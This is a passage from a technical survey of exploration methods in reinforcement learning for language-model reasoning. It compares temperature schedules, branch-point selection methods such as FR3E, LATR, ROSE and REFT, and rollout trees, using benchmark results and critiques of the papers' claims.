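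The trainer recomputes the flattened target from the current weights, so the target gets flatter as the model learns to match it. Four complete rounds of imitation would be equivalent to T = 1.2⁴, or about 2.1, so the method needs a stopping rule. Yang, Yu and colleagues started the procedure when mean entropy was below 0.08 and stopped once it was above 0.12 and accuracy was still stable. This took 6 steps for a 4B model and 15 for an 8B model. On models whose entropy had not collapsed, the same procedure made entropy rise uncontrollably within a few steps.

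They compared this with simply raising the sampling temperature to 1.2 from the same collapsed checkpoint. The averages over five mathematics benchmarks, in percent, were:

| Continuation | 4B accuracy | 4B pass@8 | 8B accuracy | 8B pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, unchanged | 29.40 | 43.27 | 34.27 | 51.60 |
| Rollouts at T = 1.2 | 30.86 | 44.70 | 35.93 | 52.66 |
| Self-imitation at T = 1.2 | 31.46 | 46.05 | 36.60 | 54.74 |

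At both model sizes, raising the sampling temperature alone gave about 70% of the improvement in accuracy. It requires changing only one setting, so it is the first thing to try. Self-imitation raised pass@8 more, but the evidence is weak because, at 8B, three extra AIME problems account for nearly all of its lead over the higher temperature. A temperature schedule modelled on TAMPO helped less than a constant temperature of 1.2 at both sizes.

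Reversing the KL divergence makes the update equivalent to an entropy bonus with no reward term, which raises entropy without targeting a particular distribution. This version restored about as much entropy, but the 8B model's pass@8 after further training was 50.12%, lower than with unchanged DAPO.

### Changing the temperature within a response

Exploratory Annealed Decoding (EAD), the method that Yang, Yang and colleagues propose in *Let It Calm*, starts each response hot and cools it down. The idea is that early tokens set the approach, while later ones carry it out. The temperature for token t is

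T_t = max( 1 + T_max − e^(t/d), T_min )

With T_max = 1.2, the response starts at 1.2. The parameter d controls how slowly it cools, and it grows with the training step s as d = min(25 + 5s, 40,000), because responses tend to get longer during training. With a floor of T_min = 0.1, the schedule works out as follows:

| Training step | d | T falls below 1 after | T reaches 0.1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
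| 0 | 25 | 5 tokens | 19 tokens |
| 100 | 525 | 96 tokens | 390 tokens |
| 1,000 | 5,025 | 916 tokens | 3,728 tokens |

At the start of training, EAD's sampling is exploratory for a handful of tokens and almost greedy after that. The main experiments capped responses at 3,072 tokens, so by step 1,000 no response would reach the minimum temperature, and by about step 3,400 every response would stay above T = 1 throughout. Over a long run, EAD therefore gradually becomes ordinary high-temperature sampling.

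EAD also holds T at 1 for the first few tokens, which often repeat a template. If this hold lasts 10 tokens and t counts from the start of the response, then until about step 6 the hot phase ends before the hold does, and no tokens are sampled hot. Counting t from the end of the template avoids this.

#### Results and the need for correction

Yang, Yang and colleagues compared EAD with fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2, using DAPO without its dynamic sampling. EAD had the highest pass@16 on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it did better only after they raised the minimum temperature to 0.8, because the 7B model tended to produce plausible but wrong solutions at very low temperatures. EAD's advantage shrank when they increased the group size to 16 rollouts. Their error estimates come from resampling the evaluation answers, so they don't include variation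 between training runs.

EAD raised pass@16 on the two small models without TIS, but it improved worst@16 steadily only with TIS. Worst@16 scores the worst of 16 answers, so it rewards reliability. Without TIS, the advantage faded over time, and one run on the 1.5B model became unstable. Yang, Yang and colleagues recommend TIS for aggressive schedules, which have a low minimum temperature and cool quickly.

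The low temperature floor is the main source of the mismatch. At T = 0.1, the sampler picks a token of probability 0.90 almost every time, so the token's weight is about 0.90. Over 100 such tokens, the weight of the whole response would be about 0.00003, and a cap can't raise weights that are too small. With a floor that low, weighting each token separately is the practical choice.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a dissertation by one of EAD's developers, reports further tests. With d starting at 500, EAD beat fixed-temperature sampling on the 2024 AIME, using Qwen3-8B-Base and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Holding d at 25 for the whole run caused an abrupt drop in performance, but letting it grow to 200 or more avoided this. Starting with a large d was stable but slow.

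In another test, a reversed schedule, min(T_min + e^(t/d), T_max), did no better than a fixed temperature. Yang concludes that the temperature has to fall during a response. But with the default values, the reversed schedule starts at 1.1 and reaches its cap of 1.2 after three tokens, so it is almost the same as a fixed temperature of 1.2. The experiment therefore doesn't test a response that starts at a low temperature and gradually moves to a higher one.

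#### Does entropy have to fall along a response?

*Let It Calm* justifies early exploration by claiming that the expected entropy of the next token can't rise from one position to the next, which it presents as a consequence of the data processing inequality. The claim is false in general. For example, a model that always writes "Result:" and then "heads" or "tails" with equal probability has an entropy of 0 at the first position and 0.69 nats at the second.

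Extra context can't, on average, increase the uncertainty about a given token, but the claim compares the uncertainty about two different tokens, token 1 and token 2. It would follow if the statistics of the text were the same at every position, but they change as a solution moves from restating the problem to picking a method. Yang's dissertation now calls the theorem a motivation rather than a strict derivation for such models.

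Several measurements suggest that a model's uncertainty falls over the course of a response. Average entropy fell with position when Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Yang also found that the effective number of continuations shrank over the course of Llama-3-70B's responses on several tasks. In a distilled 8B reasoning model, branching early gave better majority votes than branching late. Early branching would probably do better even if entropy were constant, because answers that split early share less text and make more independent mistakes.

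Even when uncertainty falls on average over a response, some late decisions can still be uncertain, and EAD samples those at its lowest temperatures. Agents are harder to schedule for, since unexpected feedback from the environment can make the next step less predictable, as Yang found. If the temperature only falls from the start, it will be low when the agent has to react to something new late in a task, so restarting the schedule after each observation seems worth trying.

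#### Following the entropy itself

A sampler can instead adjust the temperature to the uncertainty at each position. Zhuang and colleagues keep a list of recent token entropies and use a high temperature when the current entropy is in the top k percent, and a low one otherwise. With DAPO on a 1.5B model, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 26.7%, compared with 23.1% at a fixed T = 1.0 and 24.6% at 1.2. However, coverage was lower, with a pass@256 of 40.5% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 51.7% and 53.3% at the fixed temperatures and 44.4% for the untrained model.

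The method also failed in combination with Archer, which constrains updates more tightly on low-entropy tokens. With temperatures of 1.2 and 1.0, performance dropped sharply after step 100, while the training reward stayed level with the baseline. Because the training reward can miss such a failure, runs with a modified sampler need regular evaluation at the temperature intended for use. Mixing the two temperatures more evenly among the tokens largely fixed the problem.

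*Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) replaces the entropy rule with a learned one. A second policy reads the model's internal state before each token and chooses the temperature, and the task reward trains both policies together.

### Mixing temperatures within a group

Someone who doesn't know the right temperature can use several at once. Zhuang and colleagues split each prompt's rollouts among temperatures of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. On competition problems, the mixture kept pace with the fastest single temperature early on and overtook it at step 95.

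Zhuang and colleagues then kept one temperature at 1.0 and moved the other four far outside the usable range. With those four at 1.8 to 2.1, the final score was about 0.56, the same as with the best single temperature. With them at 2.8 to 3.1, it was still 0.51. The researchers interpret this as robustness, and it does show that a few sensible rollouts can be enough for training to work. It also suggests that most of the sampling was unnecessary in this setup. They could have measured what the high-temperature rollouts contributed by comparing against a run with only the T = 1.0 rollouts, which would have used a fraction of the compute.

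Gibberish from rollouts sampled at very high temperatures can distort the group statistics, just as truncated rollouts do. A prompt that the model always solves at T = 1 can look informative only because the gibberish answers fail. Logging success rates separately for each temperature would show this.

#### TGRL

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TGRL*, use the contrast between temperatures as a signal. Temperature-Grouped Reinforcement Learning samples one cold rollout at T = 0.3 and three hot ones at T = 1.2 for each prompt. The reward gap

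ΔR = mean reward of the hot rollouts − mean reward of the cold rollouts

estimates how much the prompt gains from hotter sampling. The estimate is unbiased, with variance σ²(hot)/3 + σ²(cold)/1. For a prompt with a success rate of 0.5 at both temperatures, the standard deviation is 0.58, so the estimate for a single prompt is mostly noise. Detecting a true gain of 0.1 at two standard errors would take about 130 such prompts.

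TGRL doesn't add the gap as a bonus. It computes ordinary GRPO advantages over all four rollouts, and the gap enters through the shared mean. Only the hot rollouts then update the model. Suppose one of the three hot rollouts is correct:

- If the cold rollout is wrong, the hot success gets +1.73 and each hot failure −0.58.
- If the cold rollout is correct, the hot success gets +1.00 and each hot failure −1.00.

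TGRL reinforces correct hot rollouts more strongly on prompts where the cold rollout fails. The cold rollout can also provide a training signal when all three hot rollouts get the same reward. But if only the cold rollout is correct, TGRL penalises the three hot rollouts without reinforcing the correct solution.

A second component sets how much credit each token gets. At each position, the trainer measures how much the distribution changes between the two temperatures, using the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence J, a symmetric measure of difference. A token's weight is proportional to ln(1 + J/J̄), where J̄ is the average over the response, so a token with three times the average divergence gets twice the weight of an average one. This differs from favouring uncertain tokens, because temperature changes nothing when two tokens have probability 0.5 each. An evenly balanced choice between two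 approaches therefore gets almost no credit.

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with four rollouts per prompt for every method, after a warm-up of 20 steps in which TGRL sampled only at the high temperature. Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, in percent, was:

| Method | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO at T = 0.3 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| GRPO at T = 1.2 | 67.0 | 66.2 |
| DAPO | 68.0 | 68.6 |
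| TGRL with equal token weights | 68.2 | 67.8 |
| TGRL | 69.4 | 70.2 |

Mixing temperatures improved on GRPO at both model sizes, but without the token weights it performed slightly worse than DAPO at 32B. In the full method, the token weights contributed at least as much as the mixture. The high temperature needed little tuning, since values from 1.0 to 1.6 all worked and only 0.8 was clearly worse.

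TGRL also improved results outside mathematics. A 4B model reached a pass@16 of 62.1% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, compared with 57.7% for the best baselines. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a 7B model succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 80.4% for PPO. TGRL took 6.4 hours to reach an accuracy that DAPO reached in 10.0 hours.

Response length may explain part of TGRL's improvement in mathematics. Late in the 14B run, TGRL's responses averaged 2,476 tokens, while GRPO's averaged 3,482 at T = 1.2 and 3,915 at T = 0.3. The length limit cut off 7.2% of TGRL's responses, compared with 12.4% of GRPO's at T = 1.2 and 16.0% at T = 0.3. These gaps in cutoff rate are larger than the gaps in accuracy, so some of TGRL's extra correct answers may be to problems that GRPO would have solved with a higher token limit. Equal token weights gave nearly the same training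 reward but longer responses, which suggests that the token weights, rather than broader exploration, make TGRL's responses shorter.

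## Choosing where in a response to branch

To branch, the sampler picks a token position in the response as the branch point, keeps the text before it, and samples several continuations from there. This concentrates variety in a few places, whereas a higher temperature spreads it over every token it applies to.

Suppose a problem can be solved only with a certain substitution. The model starts that substitution with probability 0.02, at one particular token, and then completes it correctly half the time. Each ordinary rollout succeeds with probability 0.01, so a group of 8 contains a solution about 8% of the time. If the sampler forced the right token in two of the eight rollouts, the chance would be about 76%. Forcing an unusual token anywhere else would not help. The position of the decisive token isn't known in advance, and branching methods differ mainly in how they estimate it.

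### Branching where the model is uncertain

The most common guess about where to branch is the position with the highest token entropy. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) identified a minority of high-entropy tokens as the forks where reasoning paths divide and, according to Kim and No, applied policy-gradient updates only to those tokens. In *Reasoning with Exploration*, Cheng and colleagues found that high-entropy regions tend to coincide with connecting words, self-checking and correction, and behaviours that are rare in the base model.

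This is good evidence that something important happens at uncertain tokens. It doesn't yet show that new continuations from those tokens find new solutions.

#### FR3E

Zheng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore*, relaunch the model from its uncertain positions. Their method, FR3E, borrows its idea from Go-Explore, an algorithm for tasks with rare rewards that first returns to a promising state and only then explores. For each prompt:

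1. The model writes a complete base response.
2. The trainer computes the entropy at every token and picks the K positions where it is highest.
3. These positions cut the response into blocks. State S_j consists of the prompt and the first j blocks.
4. The model writes M new continuations from each state, and the verifier marks them. The share of correct ones is the state's value, V(S_j).
5. A continuation from S_j with reward r gets the advantage r − V(S_j), multiplied by exp(V(S_{j−1}) − V(S_j)).

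If 2 of 8 continuations succeed from one state and 6 of 8 from the next, the multiplier at the later state is exp(−0.5), or 0.61. If the success rate instead falls from 6 of 8 to 2 of 8, the multiplier is exp(0.5), or 1.65. FR3E therefore makes smaller updates after a stretch of text that raised the success rate and larger ones after a stretch that lowered it. Zheng and colleagues intend this to guard against converging too early.

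Zheng and colleagues compared FR3E with a version of GRPO that had a raised clipping bound and filtered out zero-advantage groups. FR3E raised average accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks from 54.3% to 57.3% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 62.5% to 65.6% on the 32B model. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was already specialised in mathematics, average accuracy rose from 58.5% to 60.3%, but accuracy on the 2024 AIME did not change. Some of the gain may come from more sampling, since the two methods did not use the same amount, and they consider an exact match infeasible because FR3E generates partial responses.

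FR3E also skips the prompts that most need exploration. Before it looks for uncertain positions, it samples several responses and drops the prompt if all of them are wrong. Another weakness is that the K positions it selects can be next to each other, or so close to the final answer that a new continuation can hardly change it.

#### ARPO

In agents that use tools, the point after a tool call is a more natural place to branch. Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization (ARPO), which Dong, Mao and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper of the same name, branches there when entropy rises. A search result or an error message is text that the model did not write and may not have predicted, so the model's uncertainty about the next step is often higher.

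ARPO first samples some complete trajectories and reserves part of the rollout budget. After each tool result, it compares the entropy of the next few tokens with the entropy at the start of the trajectory. If the rise is large enough, it uses some of the reserve to sample extra continuations from that point. Because branching depends on the rise in entropy, a trajectory that is equally uncertain throughout doesn't use up the reserve. The branches share the same tool result, so the agent doesn't have to repeat a slow or expensive call.

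#### LATR

FR3E needs a complete response before it can choose a branch point. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Lookahead Tree-Based Rollouts for Enhanced Trajectory-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, branch during generation instead. Their method, LATR, starts with a single empty response and proceeds token by token:

1. Every active branch continues with its most probable token.
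2. If another token has a probability above 0.25 and is less than 0.15 behind the top one, the sampler starts a new branch with it, provided the tree has room.
3. When a branch is 20, 30 and 50 tokens old, the sampler compares its text over that stretch with its parent's. The measure is edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, divided by the length.
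4. If the distance is below 0.4 in any of these windows, the sampler removes the branch and everything that grew from it.
5. Once the tree has as many branches as the group needs rollouts, all of them continue with ordinary sampling.

The first check removes any branch that differs from its parent by fewer than 8 edits in 20 tokens. In the algorithm, a higher threshold removes more branches, but Xing and colleagues describe the opposite effect when they discuss their tuning.

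The two probability thresholds select positions where two or three likely tokens have similar probabilities, which aren't always the positions with the highest entropy. A position with two tokens at 0.5 each has an entropy of 0.69 and triggers a branch, while one with five tokens at 0.2 each has an entropy of 1.61 but doesn't, because no token exceeds 0.25. LATR also never branches where the top token has a probability of 0.575 or more. While the tree is growing, a token with probability 0.1 can't appear at all, although ordinary sampling would pick it in one rollout out of ten.

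LATR branches early. On Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression with a given value, the tree reached its maximum of 8 branches after 65 to 132 tokens on average, depending on the model. The token limit was 1,024.

Xing and colleagues also reduce the share of tree rollouts in each group during training, so that by the end it resembles normal use. The share at step i is 0.985^i on Countdown and 0.995^i on mathematics, which falls to half after about 46 and 138 steps. A tree with a single rollout can't branch, so with groups of 8, branching stops at about step 110 on Countdown and step 330 on mathematics. The runs last 500 steps, so any contribution from LATR comes in the first part of training.

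After 500 steps with DAPO's loss, Qwen2.5-3B trained with LATR reached a pass@1 of 74.7% and a pass@8 of 81.5% on Countdown, compared with 70.7% and 78.0% with ordinary sampling. On held-out problems from DAPO's mathematics set, LATR raised pass@1 from 26.8% to 32.5%, but pass@8 only from 53.1% to 54.1%. On MATH500, it did not improve pass@8 with DAPO. In mathematics, LATR seems to have made the model more reliable rather than able to solve a wider range of problems, even though the method aims at variety. Steps with LATR took about 10% longer.

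Comparing LATR with ordinary sampling on the same weights is a cleaner test of the sampler. On Countdown with the untrained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, switching from ordinary sampling to LATR raised pass@8 from 35.2% to 40.6%. On a model already trained with LATR, the same switch raised pass@8 from 77.4% to 79.9% but lowered pass@1 from 70.9% to 68.9%.

### When uncertainty is only about wording

A model that hesitates between "compute" and "calculate" has high entropy and nothing at stake. If many uncertain positions are like this, branching there produces rollouts that look different and argue the same way. LATR's pruning step exists for this reason, and the ablation by Xing and colleagues suggests that the problem is common. These are percentages on Countdown with DAPO's loss:

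| Rollouts | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 70.7 | 78.0 |
| LATR with random branch points | 69.6 | 75.8 |
| LATR without pruning | 71.0 | 78.7 |
| LATR with random pruning | 72.5 | 79.2 |
| LATR comparing only the next token | 72.1 | 80.4 |
| LATR | 74.7 | 81.5 |

Without pruning, branching at uncertain tokens barely improved on ordinary sampling. Even random pruning helped, because it made room in the tree for later branches. The rest of the gain came from removing branches that had reverted to their parent's text. Branching at random points was harmful, because it forced very improbable tokens into the rollouts and the policy moved far from its starting point within 50 steps.

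Edit distance catches branches that merge again but misses those that restate the same argument in other words. Xing and colleagues also tried comparing the branches by their embeddings, vectors that a separate model assigns to texts according to meaning. This gave a pass@1 of only 72.9%. They suspect that such embeddings capture the topic of a text better than its logic.

#### Semantic entropy

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Efficient Reasoning via Semantically Diverse Exploration*, try to screen out choices of wording before branching. In one of their examples, the position with the highest entropy offers "can" and "need", and the reasoning afterwards is identical. Their method, ROSE, takes the 20 most probable tokens at each position, looks up the model's own embedding e for each token, and measures how different the likely tokens are in meaning:

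D = 1 − Σ P(v) P(w) cos(e_v, e_w)

where the sum runs over all pairs of the 20 tokens, including each token with itself, and cos is the cosine similarity. Semantic entropy is D × H, where H is the ordinary entropy.

Two tokens with probability 0.5 each have an entropy of 0.69, however similar their meanings. If their embeddings have a similarity of 0.9, D is 0.05 and the semantic entropy is 0.03. If the similarity is 0.1, D is 0.45 and the semantic entropy is 0.31. The formula in the paper lacks the leading "1", so every uncertain position scores below zero and a completely certain one scores zero. Taking the highest score would then select the certain positions, so an implementation of ROSE needs a corrected form like the one above.

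ROSE generates one complete response, finds the position with the highest semantic entropy, and generates a new continuation from there. It then searches all the responses so far for the next branch point, and repeats until the group is full. Each new response has a 50% chance of starting from the prompt instead of a branch point.

Zhao and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems with 8 rollouts per prompt. Changing only the rule for choosing branch points gave these average pass@8 scores on four benchmarks, in percent:

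| Branch point | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.9 | 48.1 | 49.0 |
| Highest entropy | 30.3 | 48.9 | 49.3 |
| Highest semantic divergence (D) | 30.9 | 50.6 | 53.7 |
| Highest semantic entropy (D × H) | 31.7 | 51.2 | 55.8 |

Ordinary entropy did hardly better than a random position, which supports the objection. FR3E, which Zhao and colleagues ran as a baseline, also stayed within a point of GRPO on all three models. Semantic entropy's lead is less certain. Zhao and colleagues report each benchmark's best score at any point in training, which favours the run that fluctuates most. On the 8B model, about half of semantic entropy's lead over ordinary entropy comes from solving four more of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME.

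The embeddings also describe words out of context. Two signs in an equation may have similar embeddings even though the choice between them determines the result, and two very different sentence openings may lead to the same calculation.

The fresh starts mattered at least as much as the branching rule. Without them, every branch starts from one response and shares its opening. Removing them lowered the 8B model's pass@8 to 49.3%, below the 51.0% it reached with independent rollouts, and the Llama model also did worse than with independent rollouts.

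#### Steering tokens

*Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supplies tokens that differ in meaning, so it doesn't have to determine whether two candidate tokens do. Its list has nine words in six categories: reflection ("Wait"), progression ("Then"), consequence ("Therefore", "Hence"), justification ("Since", "Because"), contrast ("But", "However") and hypothesis ("If"). A small controller network picks a category based on the model's internal state.

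The controller acts only at the end of a sentence, and only if the entropy there is unusually high compared with that at recent sentence ends in the same response. It then adds a bonus δ to the logit of the chosen word so that its probability becomes about 0.5. For a word with original probability p, this requires

δ = ln( (1 − p) / p )

or 4.6 for a word at 0.01. The model still samples the token, so about half the time it writes something else. Each group has 10 rollouts, of which 8 use the controller, one uses ordinary sampling and one always takes the most probable token.

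With GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, steering raised pass@1 on a set of 500 competition problems from 62.1% to 65.6% and pass@16 from 79.4% to 80.6%. Choosing the connectives at random gave a pass@1 of 63.4% and a pass@16 of 77.2%, and always choosing "Wait" gave 63.9% and 78.2%. Both variants had a lower pass@16 than plain GRPO, so inserting connectives doesn't broaden the search by itself. Without the entropy condition, the gain in pass@1 disappeared and entropy rose well above its starting level.

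Before reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues pretrained the controller on 600,000 sentence boundaries from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, data that the baselines never received. Without this pretraining, pass@1 was 64.0% and pass@16 was 79.6%, so the gain in coverage over GRPO shrank to 0.2 points. The improvement in coverage seems to depend on what the controller learned from a stronger model. In a separate timing test, the method increased training time by 12.6%.

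Guided-RLVR adds a bonus to correct steered rollouts whose reasoning made the answer more predictable. The bonus is at most 0.002, while the reward for a correct answer is about 1, yet removing the bonus lowered pass@1 from 65.6% to 62.0%. This result needs a different explanation from the one the paper gives, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation may be responsible. When all 10 rollouts are correct, the bonuses are almost the only difference between their rewards, and the division scales them up into advantages of ordinary size. Groups that would otherwise provide no signal would then push the model towards steered reasoning. Anyone who copies the method should check how much of the update comes from all-correct groups.

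### Branching at the opening token

All entropy-based criteria favour branching where several continuations are still likely, so they miss the points where training has made one continuation almost certain and entropy is close to zero.

Kim and No argue that the first token of a response is one of these closed choices. It is usually a word such as "First", "Let" or "To", and it looks too trivial to explore; EAD, for example, deliberately holds the temperature at 1 there. They made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct begin its answers to GSM8K problems with each of its 20 most probable first tokens in turn, then let it continue normally. The top token had a mean probability of 0.653, roughly 50,000 times that of the twentieth (about 0.000013). Accuracy was 87.69% with the top token and 85.41% with the twentieth.

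The pattern held for nine pairings of model and problem set, with models of up to 72 billion parameters. Opening with the twentieth token never lowered accuracy by more than 6.3 percentage points, but the relative loss was larger on harder problems. On BigMath, accuracy fell from 31.04% to 25.38%, a loss of 18% of the correct answers, compared with 3% on GSM8K.

Raising the temperature hardly helps. Even at T = 2, the twentieth token has a probability of about 0.0018, and a group of 8 contains it 1.4% of the time.

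The opening token is worth exploring only if different openings solve different problems. Equal accuracy across openings doesn't establish this, because accuracy would also be equal if the first token had no influence and changing it were useless. Suppose that on a certain prompt, 2 of the 20 openings lead to a correct answer half the time and the other 18 never do. If all eight rollouts in a group use the most common opening, and that opening is no more likely than the others to be a good one, the group has about a 10% chance of containing a correct answer. With four different openings and two rollouts each, the chance is 28%.

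Kim and No have indirect evidence that the first token influences the rest of a response. They removed the first token from each response and measured how much the remaining text varied in meaning. It varied more in groups whose first tokens were drawn evenly from the top 20 than in ordinary groups.

#### REFT

Their method, Rollout Exploration with First-Token Diversification (REFT), changes only the start of each rollout:

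1. The sampler computes the probabilities of the first token, skipping white space and any marker that opens the reasoning, and keeps the N = 20 most probable candidates.
2. It picks K = 4 of them at random, all equally likely.
3. It writes G/K ordinary continuations from each, for example two in a group of 8.
4. The trainer scores the rollouts and updates the model exactly as before.

The number of openings matters more than their rarity. When the whole group shared one random opening (K = 1), pass@1 on GSM8K was 84.2%, slightly below GRPO's 84.5%. It was 86.3% with K = 4 and 85.8% with K = 8. Widening the list to 100 candidates lowered pass@1 to 85.1%.

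Over three training runs per model, REFT raised average pass@1 on four mathematics benchmarks by 4.2 points on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 3.1 on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 5.1 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The average gives equal weight to each benchmark, and three of the four have only 30 or 40 problems. On MATH500, the largest, pass@1 rose by 0.8 to 1.4 points. In single runs, pass@64 also rose on average, so accuracy improved without reducing coverage. REFT also helped in programming, where the first token can decide whether a program starts with an import or a function definition.

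#### The masking control

REFT's gain might come simply from interrupting a side effect of GRPO. Because GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, the model's most likely opening is reinforced for successes it didn't contribute to, and its probability rises during training.

To test this, Kim and No kept ordinary sampling but removed the first token from the loss. Pass@1 on GSM8K was 84.6%, about the same as GRPO's. REFT's sampling gave 85.8% with the same mask and 86.3% without it. Most of the gain therefore comes from training on the unusual continuations. Consistent with this, REFT's share of all-wrong groups fell below that of ordinary sampling as training went on, although by then the two runs had different policies.

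#### The uncorrected bias

REFT samples from a distribution other than the model's own, with each of the 20 candidates starting 5% of the rollouts on average. In the GSM8K example, an exact importance weight would be 0.653 / 0.05, or about 13, for the top token and about 0.0003 for the twentieth. Kim and No leave the bias uncorrected because correcting it would give the rare openings almost no weight in the update.

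The mismatch affects only one position, since the model samples every later token from its own distribution given the text so far. The update therefore improves the model's average performance over 20 equally common openings, although in use the model starts with its most likely opening about two thirds of the time. The benchmark gains show that what the model learns after "Initially" carries over to answers that begin with "To", at least when accuracy is similar across openings. If rare openings made the model worse, much of the training budget would go to fixing problems that never arise in use.

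### Where training closes off solutions

REFT shows that varying the opening helps, but it doesn't show where in a response RLVR loses solutions. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) located this loss using Countdown problems with three or four numbers. A program can list every valid solution to such a problem, so they could also see which solutions a model never tried.

They sorted the solutions by their entrance, meaning the first number and the first operation. To make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, a solution can begin with 4 ×, 7 ×, 5 − or 9 −. A model can lose a solution because it no longer enters that way (access) or because it enters and then fails (execution). Zhou and Li followed Qwen2.5-3B through their own training run with PPO, and used public checkpoints of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from a GRPO run. With 320 samples per problem, the results in percent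 were:

| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1 | 59.6 | 33.7 |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5 | 38.5 | 11.1 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1 | 75.0 | 46.7 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9 | 62.1 | 26.8 |

Accuracy rose several times over, but the model stopped finding many of its earlier solutions. Harder problems becoming unsolvable can't explain all of this loss. At step 275 of the PPO run, the model could still solve 64% of the problems it had solved at step 50, but it found only 31% of its earlier solutions.

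To separate access from execution, Zhou and Li measured how much less probable the tokens of valid solutions had become. In the PPO run, the negative log-probability per token rose by 4.50 in the entrance and by 0.28 afterwards, so a typical entrance token became about 90 times less likely and a typical later token about 1.3 times less likely. In the GRPO run, the increases were 8.08 and 0.71. Some of this may reflect phrasing, if the test text opened with words the trained model no longer uses. Under free sampling, which avoids this problem, the share of possible entrances that appeared among GRPO's valid solutions fell from 93% to 57%.

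They then gave the trained model a neutral beginning such as "Let me try: 4 \*" and let it write the rest. For entrances that the PPO model rarely chose, this raised the share of attempts that ended in a valid solution of that kind from 1.8% to 21.2%. Early in training, the same beginning had led to a solution only 11.3% of the time, so the model had become better at finishing these solutions even though it now rarely started them. In the GRPO run, the share rose less, from 10.4% to 18.8%, which suggests that failing to start these solutions was a moderate bottleneck there and a severe one in the PPO run.

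Asking for a different method in the prompt did not restore the lost solutions, and raising the temperature lowered accuracy. Blending the late layers of the trained model with their weights from step 50 raised solution coverage by 37% without lowering pass@1. These remedies all apply to a finished model, so it remains to be tested whether forcing neglected entrances during training would prevent the loss.

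The experiments strengthen the case for branching early, at the first commitment to a mathematical approach. This entrance comes after the opening words, so changing the first token may not change the approach. Countdown also favours early branching, because a problem with four numbers takes only three operations and the first determines much of the solution. On six ordinary mathematics benchmarks, Zhou and Li again found that the variety of first calculations shrank, but execution became a second bottleneck in the longer solutions.

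### Matching the branch point to the run

The opening token is the simplest place to branch, since the sampler doesn't need to measure entropy or manage a tree. Branching there suits instruction-tuned models that nearly always begin the same way, but should be avoided when lower-ranked openings reduce accuracy. On GSM8K, the base version of Gemma4-31B fell from 70.0% accuracy with the top opening to 55.3% with the twentieth, while the instruction-tuned version scored 96.7% and 96.6%. Forcing a few openings on a few hundred training prompts shows whether a model has this problem. Comparing the results prompt by prompt, as well as on average, also shows whether the openings succeed on different prompts, which they must do to be useful. If a format prescribes the first words, the branch point has to come after them.

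If responses start differently but soon commit to the same method, the first substantive step is a better place to branch. This step might be the first operation in an arithmetic puzzle or the sentence that names the approach in a proof, so finding it takes some knowledge of the task. High entropy won't mark the step once the policy has settled on one option, because entropy there will be low. Giving the model a neutral beginning for a neglected option, as Zhou and Li did, tests whether it can still complete a response using that option. If it can't, changing the branch point won't help much.

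Later branch points make sense for long solutions in which the model usually starts well and then goes wrong. FR3E's state values can help find where responses go wrong. This involves relaunching the model from several positions in each of a sample of failed responses and seeing where the success rate drops. If a response can no longer succeed after its first paragraph, it needs an earlier branch point, however uncertain the later tokens are. Testing 10 positions with 8 continuations each requires 80 partial rollouts per response, so the method is practical only for a sample.

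For branching in the middle of a response, the evidence favours checking that the branches diverge, as LATR does, over relying on entropy alone. LATR needs tokens with similar probabilities, so it finds fewer places to branch after entropy has collapsed. For agents, the first tokens after a tool result are natural places to branch, especially when results are hard to predict. Wherever the branches start, some responses in each group should be generated from the prompt. In ROSE's experiments, generating about half of the new responses independently worked best on all three models.

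## Growing and crediting trees of rollouts

Branching repeatedly from the same responses turns a group of rollouts into a tree. The prompt is the root, each node is a stretch of text such as a reasoning step or one turn of an agent, and each leaf is a finished rollout with its own reward. A tree can produce more finished rollouts from the same number of generated tokens, and it can show which step made the difference between success and failure. Both benefits come from rollouts sharing text, but this sharing also means that each rollout provides less information about the prompt.

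### What shared prefixes save and lose

Suppose the sampler writes M complete rollouts and then adds n branches, each starting at a uniformly chosen depth of an existing rollout. A branch generates only the text after its starting point, which is half a rollout on average. The tree therefore has M + n leaves and costs as many tokens as

M + n/2

complete rollouts. Two rollouts with six branches give 8 leaves for the price of 5. However many branches the sampler adds, it can't quite double the number of leaves per token. The saving also applies only to generation. If the trainer processes every leaf as a separate sequence, it still pays for the shared text once per leaf.

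Leaves that share text tend to succeed or fail together. If the rewards of any two leaves in the same tree have correlation ρ, and separate trees are independent, then N leaves reveal as much about the prompt's average reward as

N / (1 + ρ(Σm²/N − 1))

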